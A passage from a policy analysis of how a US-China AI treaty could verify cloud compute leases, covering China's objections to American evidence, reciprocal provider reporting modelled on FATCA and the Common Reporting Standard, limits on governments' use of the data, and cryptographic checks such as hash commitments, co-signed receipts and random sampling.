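Neither ministry mentioned treaty verification, and such strong language is routine. A month earlier, the commerce ministry had expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The tone is weak evidence of how China would treat cloud records.

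China regards a lease between a Shanghai company and a data centre in Malaysia as ordinary trade that Washington has no right to interfere in. If a provider disclosed the lease to get an American licence, China would object to the disclosure for the same reason it objects to the licence. The licence files are therefore the evidence China has most reason to reject, even though they are probably the best evidence about large Chinese leases abroad.

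### The Shenzhen meeting

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

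Both descriptions come from the American side, and neither includes a way to check compliance. Cloud records probably couldn't help with Bessent's version, because a provider knows how many chips a customer rented but not whether an officer approved a strike.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left unresolved. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and he counted the curbs on remote access as an achievement.

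At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. American officials could use it to ask privately about a suspicious lease, which would fit China's preference for consultation.

### Objections that treaty design could meet

China could reasonably refuse to answer an accusation based on evidence it cannot see. A treaty could address this by allowing only listed records, such as contracts, invoices and metered chip-hours, and excluding intercepted messages and anything from inside a customer's account. Material collected under Section 702, the American foreign intelligence power, would then never reach the treaty body. The United States could still use that material to decide which invoices to request, and China would suspect it of doing so.

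Drafters who want provider records to count as evidence would have to name them in the treaty, because copying the wording of Article IV would not be enough. An invoice is a business document, not clearly technical information like a satellite photograph. If a provider handed over an invoice under an American legal order, China would also dispute that the order was consistent with respect for sovereignty.

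The CTBT also partly addresses the charge that national evidence is selective. A government can ask the treaty organisation to certify a monitoring station that the government runs. The organisation checks that the station meets international standards and arranges to authenticate its data. With the council's agreement, the station becomes a "cooperating national facility", and the organisation's data centre must request its data if a member asks. An AI treaty could apply this procedure to a provider's billing system. Once the treaty body had certified the system, the body could ask about any period or customer, and Washington could no longer choose which leases it saw.

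Equal access would be harder to arrange. The CTBT gives all members an "equal right of verification", whatever their wealth or technology, and in practice China receives the same seismic data as the United States. No similar arrangement exists for cloud records. China would need comparable information about American developers, so other countries' providers, and American companies that train models on their own chips, would also have to report.

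A right of reply would be simple to include, and it could be more generous than the CTBT's. Nuclear inspectors have to hurry because some of the evidence decays, including a xenon isotope with a half-life of five days. Invoices last for years, so a treaty could give China several weeks to find the company and ask about the lease. The delay would be dangerous only if the lease were still running. China might also want a voting rule like the one it won in 1996, but that would require a larger council than the two-member one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

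The most difficult procedural problem is that the records could be used for other purposes. CTBT members may use confidential data from the treaty organisation only in connection with the treaty. That limit works when the organisation gives information to its members. Licence files would go from a member to the organisation, and BIS would already have them for enforcement. Promising not to use China's declarations in export enforcement would be a large concession from an administration that has just restricted such leases.

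### Objections that would remain

Better procedure would not remove China's objection to American jurisdiction over leases in other countries. As long as Washington restricts Chinese companies' access to chips, its evidence about them will be a product of those restrictions. Malaysia could get round this by collecting the records under its own law. The data centre is on Malaysian territory, so China could not easily call that long-arm jurisdiction, although it might say that Malaysia had acted under American pressure.

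China might also object to any outside finding about its conduct, however the treaty body reached it. Its doctrine treats transparency as something each state grants voluntarily, but an effective treaty will sometimes reveal what a member wanted to hide. If this is the real objection, meeting China's procedural demands would only lead to new ones.

The CTBT negotiations offer some evidence against that reading. China lowered the number of votes it wanted required to approve an inspection from 34 to 30, accepted that satellite data could start an inspection, and signed. A government determined to avoid outside scrutiny could have refused to sign, as India did. But China has given up little so far, because the treaty is not in force.

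China's caution was not unusual either. In 1984 the American vice-president, George Bush, proposed a chemical weapons treaty with inspections "anytime, anywhere". When Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that the Soviet Union could accept them, American officials reconsidered, and in 1991 they proposed a much weaker procedure. Israel, a close American partner, wanted the right to keep CTBT inspectors out of sensitive sites. States with military secrets tend to resist inspection, but this does not prove that they intend to cheat. How China has reacted to evidence others presented about it, such as the American allegation in 2026 that it had conducted a secret nuclear test, is a better guide to how it would treat a rival's evidence than its negotiating positions are.

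China's case is also weaker against cloud records than against satellite images. A country without good satellites may be unable to check another country's images, but Beijing has authority over one of the two parties to a lease. It can order the Shanghai company to produce its contract and payment records, then compare them with the American invoice. If the invoice is false, China could give the company's records to the treaty body, provided it was willing to make exceptions to its laws on disclosure to foreigners. If China rejected the invoice without offering those records, the other council members would have a reason to vote for an inquiry.

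## The case for a treaty that makes every country's providers report

Governments could avoid much of the argument over the Shanghai company's lease by agreeing beforehand which records all providers must supply. Under a reciprocal treaty, each party's cloud providers would report the same facts, under the same rules, about their customers from the other countries in the treaty. An American provider with a data centre in Malaysia would report its Chinese customers there, and Alibaba, which also has data centres in Malaysia, would report its American ones. OVHcloud in France and Core42 in the United Arab Emirates would file the same form.

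China would find a provider's report under such a treaty harder to dismiss than a file from a US export office. Its negotiators complained in the 1990s that only a privileged few countries had good satellites, but many countries have a cloud provider. China would have accepted the duty to report by treaty, so the duty would not be American law applied abroad. And if China rejected American companies' reports, it would invite the United States to reject Alibaba's.

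The duty would also make changing providers less useful. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, customers and providers may move to places with lighter rules, even if that country has a large share of the market. Under a general duty, a Chinese developer that left an American provider for one in the Gulf would still appear in a report. Beijing would have more trouble blaming Washington for a discrepancy in the Gulf provider's figures.

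Identical rules would expose China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rent more AI compute from American providers than American companies rent from Chinese ones. The treaty could reduce the imbalance by also covering companies' use of their own chips, which *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests recording for domestic safety reasons. Google would then have to report the chips it uses to train its own models. That information would be valuable to China, but nobody outside Google would have an invoice to check it against.

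### Published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Five include reports on compute use, and two include know-your-customer (KYC) rules for providers. Only one, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, includes both. The proposals differ most on who would file the reports and who would receive them, details that these counts mostly leave out.

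Scher and colleagues give the clearest account of an international body that would receive the reports. Within 120 days of their draft treaty taking effect, each government would send a technical body a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The register would give the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. It would not list tenants, so it could show that the Malaysian data centre had 10,000 chips but not that a Chinese company was renting them.

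*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which cloud providers would report how much compute their customers use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes reports to regulators that would add to what governments know about who owns chips. The table compares these with three proposals from earlier sections.

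| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Governments | Chip clusters and large training runs | An international technical body |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Cloud providers | Suspicious activity by large customers | Unspecified "oversight bodies" |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Data centres | A registry of what their chips were doing | Other countries' verifiers |
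| Scholefield and colleagues | Cloud providers | Compute used by customers | "A designated authority" |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Cloud providers and AI developers | Large-scale compute use | Regulators |
| Heim and colleagues | Cloud providers | Frontier AI customers | The US government, or an ally's for customers based there |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* comes closest to the scheme considered here, because it would let an international body impose the KYC duty on providers. None of the six papers describes a form that every country's providers would file about named customers, or a procedure for comparing that form with what the customer's government has declared.

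Provider reporting needs less new technology than many of the alternatives, because providers already meter chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals it surveys depend on tools that are not yet good enough for the purpose, such as metering built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

### How a reciprocal scheme could work

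The company that operates the chips is best placed to report, because it measures their use. It could report to the government of the country where the chips are, as a bank branch does under the international tax rules described below. The American provider's Malaysian data centre would then file with a Malaysian authority. Malaysia would forward the report to the treaty body and send a copy to Beijing. Washington would get the report from the treaty body along with everyone else, although it could still compel the provider to hand over the underlying records.

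A threshold in chip-hours would suit a treaty better than one based on the size of a cluster. American export rules use cluster size, so they miss a long lease of slightly too few chips. Suppose providers had to report any customer that used 100,000 H100-hours in a quarter, with other chips converted by TPP. At the speed assumed for the Malaysian lease, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so:

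100,000 × 1.4 × 10^18 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 operations

The threshold of 100,000 chip-hours is equivalent to about a seventh of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. A customer would reach the threshold by running 46 H100s for the whole quarter, or 760 for five and a half days. The Malaysian lease, at 21.6 million chip-hours, is 216 times the threshold.

Governments could cope with the number of reports. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. If each were as fast as an H100 and every customer were exactly at the reporting threshold, there would be about 440,000 reports a quarter. The real number would be far lower, because a few companies use most of the chips.

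A customer could still split its work among seven providers. If each supplied slightly less than 100,000 hours, the customer would come close to the prohibited total without any provider having to file a report. Heim and colleagues consider this kind of splitting difficult under the 10^26 threshold of Biden's executive order, since a customer would need more than ten providers with very large clusters. Here it would need only clusters of 46 chips, which are much easier to find. The treaty could require all providers to report every account of a company once any of them had reported it, but that would not catch a customer that stayed under the reporting threshold at every provider.

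The report itself could be short.

| Field | Entry for the Malaysian lease | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The Shanghai company and its registration number | A reseller or shell company may have signed the contract |
| Ultimate parent | Name and country of headquarters | The provider relies on documents from the customer |
| Chip type | H100 | Few, since the price depends on the type |
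| Chip-hours | 21.6 million | The figure may include idle time |
| Location | A site code that matches the treaty body's chip register | Customers can work from anywhere, so it does not locate the user |
| Dates | First and last day of use | Few |

Prices, staff names, code, training data and the customer's stated purpose would stay with the provider.

Reports would have to be quarterly to be much use. Under the tax rules, governments exchange each calendar year's data by the following September. On that schedule, the record of a lease that ran from January to March 2026 might not reach the treaty body until September 2027, a year and a half after the lease ended. For the largest leases, even quarterly reports would arrive after the training run. The drafters could require advance notice of those leases, as Scher and colleagues do for physical transfers of chips, with 14 days' notice.

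To match the reports with declarations, the treaty body would need each company to have the same identifier in every country. Financial regulators created such an identifier, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, after the 2008 crisis, and its register can link a company to its ultimate parent. With such a code, the treaty body could add up what providers had reported for each parent company, group the totals by country, and compare them with each government's declaration.

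The comparison could also expose a provider that had failed to report a lease. If China declared a lease in Malaysia that no provider had reported, the treaty body would ask Malaysia why. It could also check providers' reports against the chip register, using what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The operator of a data centre with 50,000 chips would have to account for 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. Leases, internal use and idle time must add up to that total, so an operator that hid a lease of 21.6 million chip-hours would have to claim that a fifth of its capacity had been idle or used for something else.

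Many discrepancies would be innocent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), importing and exporting countries both declare their trade in certain chemicals, and their figures regularly disagree, partly because countries count mixtures and shipping dates differently. An AI treaty body should therefore first ask both governments privately about a discrepancy, and take the matter to its council only if they cannot explain it.

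### FATCA and the American exception

Governments have already built a system like this for bank accounts, and it started with an American law that other countries resented. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping American clients hide money from the tax authorities and paid $780 million. The next year Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which required foreign banks to find their American customers and report them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If a bank refused, anyone paying it interest or dividends from the United States had to withhold 30% of the payment.

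Congress did not need any foreign government's consent, because few large banks could give up American investments. But many banks would have broken privacy or secrecy laws at home by complying, so the US Treasury negotiated agreements with their governments. Under the more common type, Model 1, banks report to their own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, they report to the IRS directly. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) counts agreements with 113 countries.

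Many Model 1 agreements are reciprocal, but the exchange is unequal. A partner country sends the IRS the balance of each American's account and identifies Americans who control certain companies with accounts. In return, the IRS sends details of the interest, some dividends and other income from American sources paid to the partner's residents. It does not send balances or the names of people who control companies. In the agreements, the United States acknowledges that the exchange should be equivalent and promises to support legislation to make it so. President Obama requested that legislation in several budgets, but Congress did not pass it.

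China and the United States agreed in substance on a Model 1 arrangement in June 2014, which was enough for Washington to spare Chinese banks the 30% withholding. Ten years later they had still not signed it. Hong Kong signed a Model 2 agreement in November 2014, so its banks report directly to the IRS.

FATCA resembles the American chip rule of November 2026. Congress used access to American investments to make foreign banks report, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is using access to American chips to make foreign data centres apply for licences. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach" in which countries would get advanced chips only if they adopted compute oversight. They compare it with access to the American banking system, which requires compliance with international anti-money-laundering rules.

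The IRS has also struggled to use the data that FATCA requires from foreign banks. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2018 that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and was still not ready to enforce it. Many of the banks' reports lacked a valid taxpayer number, so the IRS could not match them with a tax return. Provider reports without a reliable company identifier would have the same problem.

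### The Common Reporting Standard

Once banks had built systems to find American customers, other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain had negotiated the Model 1 agreement with the United States, and in 2013 they said they would use it among themselves. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed the idea into the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which it published in 2014.

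Under the CRS, banks identify accounts held by residents of other participating countries and report the balance, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to their own country's tax authority. Once a year, that authority sends the data to the account holder's country of residence. Parrinello explains that before 2014, tax authorities generally had to ask for information about a particular person and give grounds for suspicion.

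According to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances*, a report on its December 2025 tax transparency meeting, 116 jurisdictions exchange data through the system and 13 more have committed to start by 2028. The exchanges cover 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion.

China takes part fully in the CRS. It signed the multilateral agreement in December 2015, told its banks to begin checking customers in July 2017, and first exchanged data in September 2018. Chinese banks report foreign customers under an international standard, and China accepts automatic reports from foreign banks about its own residents. In 2025 several provincial tax offices publicised cases against people with undeclared income abroad, and press reports linked these cases to CRS data.

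China's participation in the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) for financial accounts is the best evidence that it would consider reciprocal reporting on cloud customers, but the incentives differ. CRS data goes to the customer's own government, which wants to collect the tax. A cloud provider's report would go to an international body that includes rival governments, and it could show that the customer's government had broken a treaty. Beijing would also get a copy of reports on Chinese customers, which would give China some reason to take part, since its officials may not know what computing Chinese companies rent abroad.

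To receive data under the CRS, a country must be able to collect and send data of the required standard. The agreement takes effect between two countries once each has listed the other as a partner. Either can suspend the exchange if the other seriously fails to comply, for instance by failing to protect the data. Some places with no income tax, such as the Cayman Islands, have chosen to send data without receiving any. Parrinello notes criticism that the reciprocity rule keeps out poorer countries that lack the staff and systems to collect the data, and recommends relaxing it for them. An AI treaty should also relax the rule, because its members would want reports from a small country with one large data centre whether or not that country could use the data it got back.

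The United States has stayed outside the CRS. It gets much of what it wants through FATCA and would have to share more information if it joined. Washington is in a similar position on AI compute, since it can already obtain American providers' records on Chinese customers without giving anything in return. It would need another reason to accept a mutual reporting duty, most likely that it cannot see what Chinese companies rent from providers beyond its reach.

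### What the tax system catches and misses

Countries that take part in the automatic exchange of information (AEOI) review one another's work. The OECD's *Peer Reviews of the Effectiveness of Implementation of the AEOI Standard* describes reviews of each jurisdiction's laws, how well it collects the data at home, and whether it sends the data properly. The OECD (2025) update rates the legal frameworks of 114 of 118 jurisdictions as in place, though some of these need improvement, and rates most jurisdictions "On Track" in practice. The reviewers are less satisfied with the banks and other institutions that do the reporting, and have begun a second round of reviews.

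The CRS seems to have reduced tax evasion substantially, at least in one well-administered country. A study of Danish tax data, which Parrinello summarises, found that it closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. The OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* credits international transparency standards with at least €135 billion in extra revenue since 2009. Not all of that revenue came from the CRS, which did not exist in the first years of the period.

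But tax havens report about 40% less wealth than researchers at the EU Tax Observatory, Parrinello's institute, believe the havens hold. The shortfall has several causes, most of which have a counterpart in cloud computing.

Shell companies are probably the most serious problem. In countries that shared their figures, tax authorities could match between 82% and 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer. But in Denmark and Britain they could identify the owners of only about 60% of the passive companies that banks had to report. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other entities held 3% of the accounts but 48% of the money. A treaty body would constantly face the harder task of identifying companies' owners, because almost every customer that rents thousands of chips is a company.

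Exemptions that depend on a customer's description of itself have also worked badly. Banks need not name the owners of an "active" company, one that does real business instead of just holding investments, and the company itself initially declares whether it is active. A bank that wants to keep the customer has little reason to question that declaration. The American chip rule has a similar weakness in its exemption for commercial recommender systems. A reciprocal treaty would do better without exemptions based on purpose, even though providers would then have to report many harmless leases.

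Some tax evaders have arranged to be reported by companies they control. Leaked records from a large bank in the Isle of Man showed that the bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth of customers from CRS countries. Under the rules, that duty fell to investment funds, trust companies and other firms, some of which belonged to the customers. A cloud provider could likewise pass its reporting duty to resellers if a treaty allowed it. The operator of the chips should therefore remain responsible for the report and refuse to serve any reseller that will not name its users.

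Others moved their money into assets the CRS did not cover. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or $45 billion, went into British property. An AI developer could similarly buy chips instead of renting them. Some people bought citizenship in a second country to hide where they lived, and deposits in tax havens from countries that sold citizenship rose by about half. Companies can move too. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A form that recorded only the headquarters would then have listed it as Singaporean, so providers should also report who controls the company.

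Finally, the same rules produced very different results depending on who enforced them. In tax havens with strong enforcement, customers moved up to 73% more money back home. Where enforcement was weak, researchers found no response to the CRS. A treaty that relied on host countries would need similar reviews of their enforcement, and Malaysia or the UAE might not want to be strict with some of its largest foreign investors.

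### The Iraq inspections

Even an accurate report could do harm if a government used it for another purpose. American officials could take the Shanghai company's name from a treaty report and open an export case or impose sanctions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* supports some uses of this kind. It would let governments use an international registry of chip production and sales to refuse export licences and coordinate trade restrictions, and it suggests aligning providers' customer checks with American and UN sanctions lists. China would have little reason to join a treaty that allowed them to do this.

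Both sides worry about spying. Heim and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to misuse any access they gain through compute oversight. They cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese companies and citizens to help the intelligence services when asked, and orders that gave the US government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. A list of a country's largest AI clusters and their users would help anyone planning to break into those clusters.

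China could point to a case where this happened. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee most of the work. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so governments lent it experts and equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane.

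Iraqi officials hid documents and equipment and moved them as inspectors approached. From about 1996, UNSCOM listened to Iraqi security communications to find out how they did this, with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence. The United States wanted President Saddam Hussein out of power, and the units that hid the evidence also protected him. Recordings that helped inspectors find documents could therefore also help the United States find him.

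In early 1999 the Washington Post and other newspapers reported that American intelligence had gone further. UNSCOM used radio relays to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi industrial sites to Baghdad. According to the Post, Americans had hidden equipment in that system to intercept Iraqi military communications, and had not told UNSCOM.

By then the inspections were over. In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Their targets included buildings belonging to the security organisations the inspectors had been investigating. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, often while concealing things from them, and after the bombing it refused to let UNSCOM return. UN disarmament inspectors stayed out for almost four years.

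The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission in December 1999. Its inspectors were UN employees, not staff on loan from governments. Its chairman, Hans Blix, would accept tips from intelligence agencies but did not want to give them information in return.

Provider reporting carries less of this danger, because no foreigner would have to install anything in China. But an AI treaty body could not adopt Blix's one-way rule in full. Member governments need to see enough evidence to decide whether another state has complied, and Scher and colleagues propose that their technical body share information about declared training runs with both Washington and Beijing. So the treaty would have to control what governments did with the information.

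### Limiting how governments use the reports

Tax treaties already restrict how governments use the data they exchange. Under the convention that provides the legal basis for most Common Reporting Standard (CRS) exchanges, a government may normally use the data it receives only for tax matters. It may use the data for other purposes only if the country that sent it agrees and that country's law allows the use. An AI treaty could similarly let governments use provider reports only to judge compliance with the treaty, and explicitly bar their use for export enforcement or sanctions.

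Even then, an official who had read about the Shanghai lease in a treaty report could ask the provider for the contract under export law and claim that the report had not prompted the request. American criminal law addresses a similar problem when prosecutors force a witness to testify in return for immunity. They cannot use the testimony or anything it led them to. If they later charge the witness, the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Kastigar v. United States* requires them to prove that all their evidence came from a legitimate independent source. Congress could place the same burden on export investigators who pursued a lease after it had appeared in a treaty report. They could still use a licence application that the provider had filed before the report.

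China might ask what would stop Congress from repealing the rule. Census answers were confidential under American law until Congress suspended that protection in 1942, during the Second World War. The Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. A use limitation is therefore hardest to trust in a crisis, when governments would most want the data.

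The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the most developed rules for protecting commercial secrets during verification. It covers thousands of ordinary chemical plants, whose owners feared that inspectors would reveal their processes to competitors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, may request only the information it needs for its task. Its staff grade documents by sensitivity and may see only those they need for their work. They must store data, as far as possible, in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Member states may use confidential information from the OPCW only in connection with the convention.

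An AI treaty body could copy most of this and also avoid collecting names until it needed them. The CWC requires governments to declare national totals for certain chemicals as well as figures for individual plants. Provider reports could start with totals too. Suppose providers in other countries recorded 30 million H100-hours for Chinese companies in a quarter, and China declared 8.4 million. The treaty body would know that 21.6 million hours were missing without learning about the Shanghai company. It would then ask the host countries' authorities for the names. If the totals had matched, the names would have stayed with those authorities.

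Totals can match by chance, or because a government has exaggerated one lease to conceal another, so the treaty body would have to inspect some individual records at random. Aggregation also doesn't hide information a government already has. Washington can demand American companies' files directly, so aggregation would protect those companies' customers from Washington much less than it would protect the customers of Alibaba and the Gulf providers.

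Enforcement should also involve more than one government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under such a rule, the United States could need the consent of the country that supplied a treaty report before using it in a sanctions case. If that country were Malaysia, it would often have good commercial reasons to refuse.

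The transition needs its own rule, because early declarations would reveal leases that companies had arranged without a licence. The IRS dealt with a similar problem between 2009 and 2018 by offering lower penalties to taxpayers who disclosed offshore accounts. More than 56,000 came forward and paid $11.1 billion in tax, interest and penalties. BIS could likewise offer lower penalties to providers that reported existing Chinese leases within, say, six months.

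Penalties for leaks are harder to design. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that outlast their employment, and the Director-General can discipline them and waive their legal immunity after a serious breach. States can take disputes about confidentiality to a special commission, but the organisation is not liable for what its staff reveal. These rules would deter a clerk from selling the Shanghai company's records, but would do much less to deter a government that had received the records lawfully and decided to misuse them.

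The main penalty against a government is to stop sending it data. In 2019 hackers stole the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, including some that other countries had sent under the CRS. Several partners withheld further data until Bulgaria had improved its security. Countries can also suspend exchanges for political reasons, as Switzerland did when it stopped exchanging tax information with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

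Suspension worked on Bulgaria because it wanted its partners' data. If American officials used a treaty report to prosecute the Malaysian provider, China could stop reporting, but the United States would still have access to American companies' records. The threat to stop reporting would deter the United States only if Alibaba and other providers beyond American reach had customers it wanted to know about.

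## The case for evidence that does not depend on a company's word

Reciprocal reporting would give China and the United States the same kinds of reports, but every report would still come from a company that has to obey a government. Washington could order the American provider in Malaysia to inflate a lease, and Beijing could order Alibaba to leave one out. The false report would look the same as an honest one. Some researchers therefore treat a provider's log as testimony and want verification to rest on evidence that each side can check for itself.

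Company records can still be useful when inspectors do not trust them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies collude. A data centre's operator would write a "manifest" of what its machines were doing and when. Inspectors would use the manifest to decide what to check, but would not believe an entry until it had passed a check.

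*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives company records a larger role. AI companies and cloud providers would declare which large clusters they own and how they use them, and inspectors would test those declarations. Audits of financial documents are only a supplement, because a company could forge them. Reports from providers could also help to assign blame, because a provider is better placed than an international inspector to notice a violation in its own building and may be complicit if it doesn't report one.

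Harack and colleagues point out that a company may show inspectors a genuine information system while keeping a second one secret, and that it is very hard to prove that no second system exists.

All three works mainly address a state that hides work on its own chips. But in the Malaysian example, Washington wants to know whether China left a lease out of its declaration, and China wants to know whether an American company made the lease up. Sensors and inspections help more with Washington's question than with China's.

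### Four ways a record can mislead

A provider record can mislead through fabrication, omission, selective disclosure or wrong attribution of the customer. Each calls for a different check.

| Problem | How it could affect the Malaysian lease | Main check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The provider invents the lease or doubles its size | A receipt that the customer has signed | Whether provider and customer colluded |
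| Omission | The provider never enters the lease in its books | Chip inventory, power use and captured traffic | Who the customer was |
| Selective disclosure | Washington passes on this lease but withholds similar American ones | A hash of the full list, then random sampling | Leases missing from the list |
| Wrong attribution | The record names a shell company in Singapore | A signing key tied to a verified company | Who ultimately controls that company |

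Technology helps least with wrong attribution. A sensor can measure what a chip is doing, but it cannot show who owns the shell company using it. The treaty body would still depend on company registers and know-your-customer checks to establish ownership.

### Fixing the records in advance

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A company can therefore make what cryptographers call a commitment by handing over the hash of a record while keeping the record secret. The company can then prove years later that it has not altered the record.

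Every month, a provider could hash the billing entry for each lease, then keep hashing the results together in pairs until a single hash represented the whole list. It would send that hash to the treaty body, along with the number of entries and the total chip-hours. If the treaty body later asked for one entry, the provider would supply it along with the intermediate hashes needed to recompute the final one. A list of 440,000 entries would require 19 of these intermediate hashes.

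Invoice contents are predictable, so someone who suspected the Shanghai company could hash likely combinations of name, dates and number of chips until one matched. The provider would prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

Committing to a record by sending its hash in advance makes it harder to invent a lease later to contradict a declaration, but it does not make the record true, because a false record can be hashed too. Suppose the provider sends the record's hash in April and China files its declaration in May. An American official who wanted to embarrass China in June could not add a lease without changing the hash, and in April nobody would have known which leases China would declare.

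Commitment also makes selective disclosure visible. Washington could still withhold an entry, but the treaty body would know how many entries there were and could ask for any missing one by number.

Harack et al. and Cankaya apply commitments to the code and data that pass through a data centre. We infer from their designs that commitments could also be used for invoices, which would be a simple technical extension.

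### Receipts that both sides sign

A commitment shows that a record existed by a certain date, but not that the lease existed. The customer can help show that by digitally signing receipts. A company makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and the document unchanged. Each week the provider would send the Shanghai company a receipt listing the chips, hours and site. The company would check the receipt against its own logs, both companies would sign it, and each would keep a copy. A customer that refused to sign would lose access to the chips.

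Washington could force an American provider to sign a false receipt, but it could not force a company in Shanghai to sign one. If China disputed the lease, it would have to explain a Chinese company's signature. The provider must not issue the customer's key, or China could claim that the provider had signed for both parties. A Chinese certification authority could issue the key instead, because Chinese law has recognised electronic signatures since 2005.

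This check suits rented compute better than a company's use of its own chips, because the provider and the customer answer to rival governments. They would have to collude to deceive everyone, but they may have a commercial reason to do so. A provider without an export licence and a customer that badly wants the chips would both prefer to have no receipt. A shell company could also sign truthfully in its own name without revealing who controls it.

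The idea of signed receipts for cloud leases is again an inference. The nearest published mechanism is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, where chips would sign certificates stating which code and data produced a result. A limited version is already available as open-source software. A version that could withstand a hostile state would need security features that nobody could disable without being noticed, and such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification.

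Nvidia's security features can already attest to the work done on a single chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that they are not ready to do this for a full frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips.

### Sampling the committed records

Once a provider has committed to a list, the treaty body can check a random sample instead of every entry. If a fraction p of the entries is false and the body checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one false entry is:

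1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the entries are false, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true one. The chance that all 300 checks do so is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is about 95%. Cankaya gives figures for other sample sizes.

| Entries checked | Chance of finding one if 1% are false | Chance of finding one if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
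| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Checking a sample of 300 entries works about as well on a list of 440,000 as on a list of 44,000, so sampling takes little work even when the list is long.

The formula assumes that checkers recognise every false entry they examine. If they miss a good forgery half the time, the chance that 300 checks find a problem falls from 95% to 78%.

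The formula also treats all entries alike. That is reasonable for millions of similar AI queries, but a single large lease could break a treaty. One false lease among 440,000 entries has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being in a sample of 300. The treaty body would do better to pick chip-hours at random and examine the lease each belongs to. In a data centre with 50,000 chips, the Shanghai company's lease would make up a fifth of the chip-hours over its 90 days. Ten picks from that period would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of including at least one chip-hour from that lease.

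A treaty body that checks a provider's list of leases cannot detect a lease the provider never entered, even if inspectors check every entry. A clean sample limits how much of the list can be false, but not how much computing the list leaves out. Finding that computing takes evidence from outside the provider's books.

### Capturing a data centre's traffic

The data that enters and leaves a data centre is one source of evidence that does not depend on the company's word. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in four steps.

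1. The device hashes all the data that passes through it and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side.
2. A splitter made of fused glass fibre gives the operator an identical copy of that signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing except hashes is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the operator must produce the data behind them.

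The operator fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match the hash. It could still leave a job out of its manifest, but it would then have to account for traffic it had already committed to.

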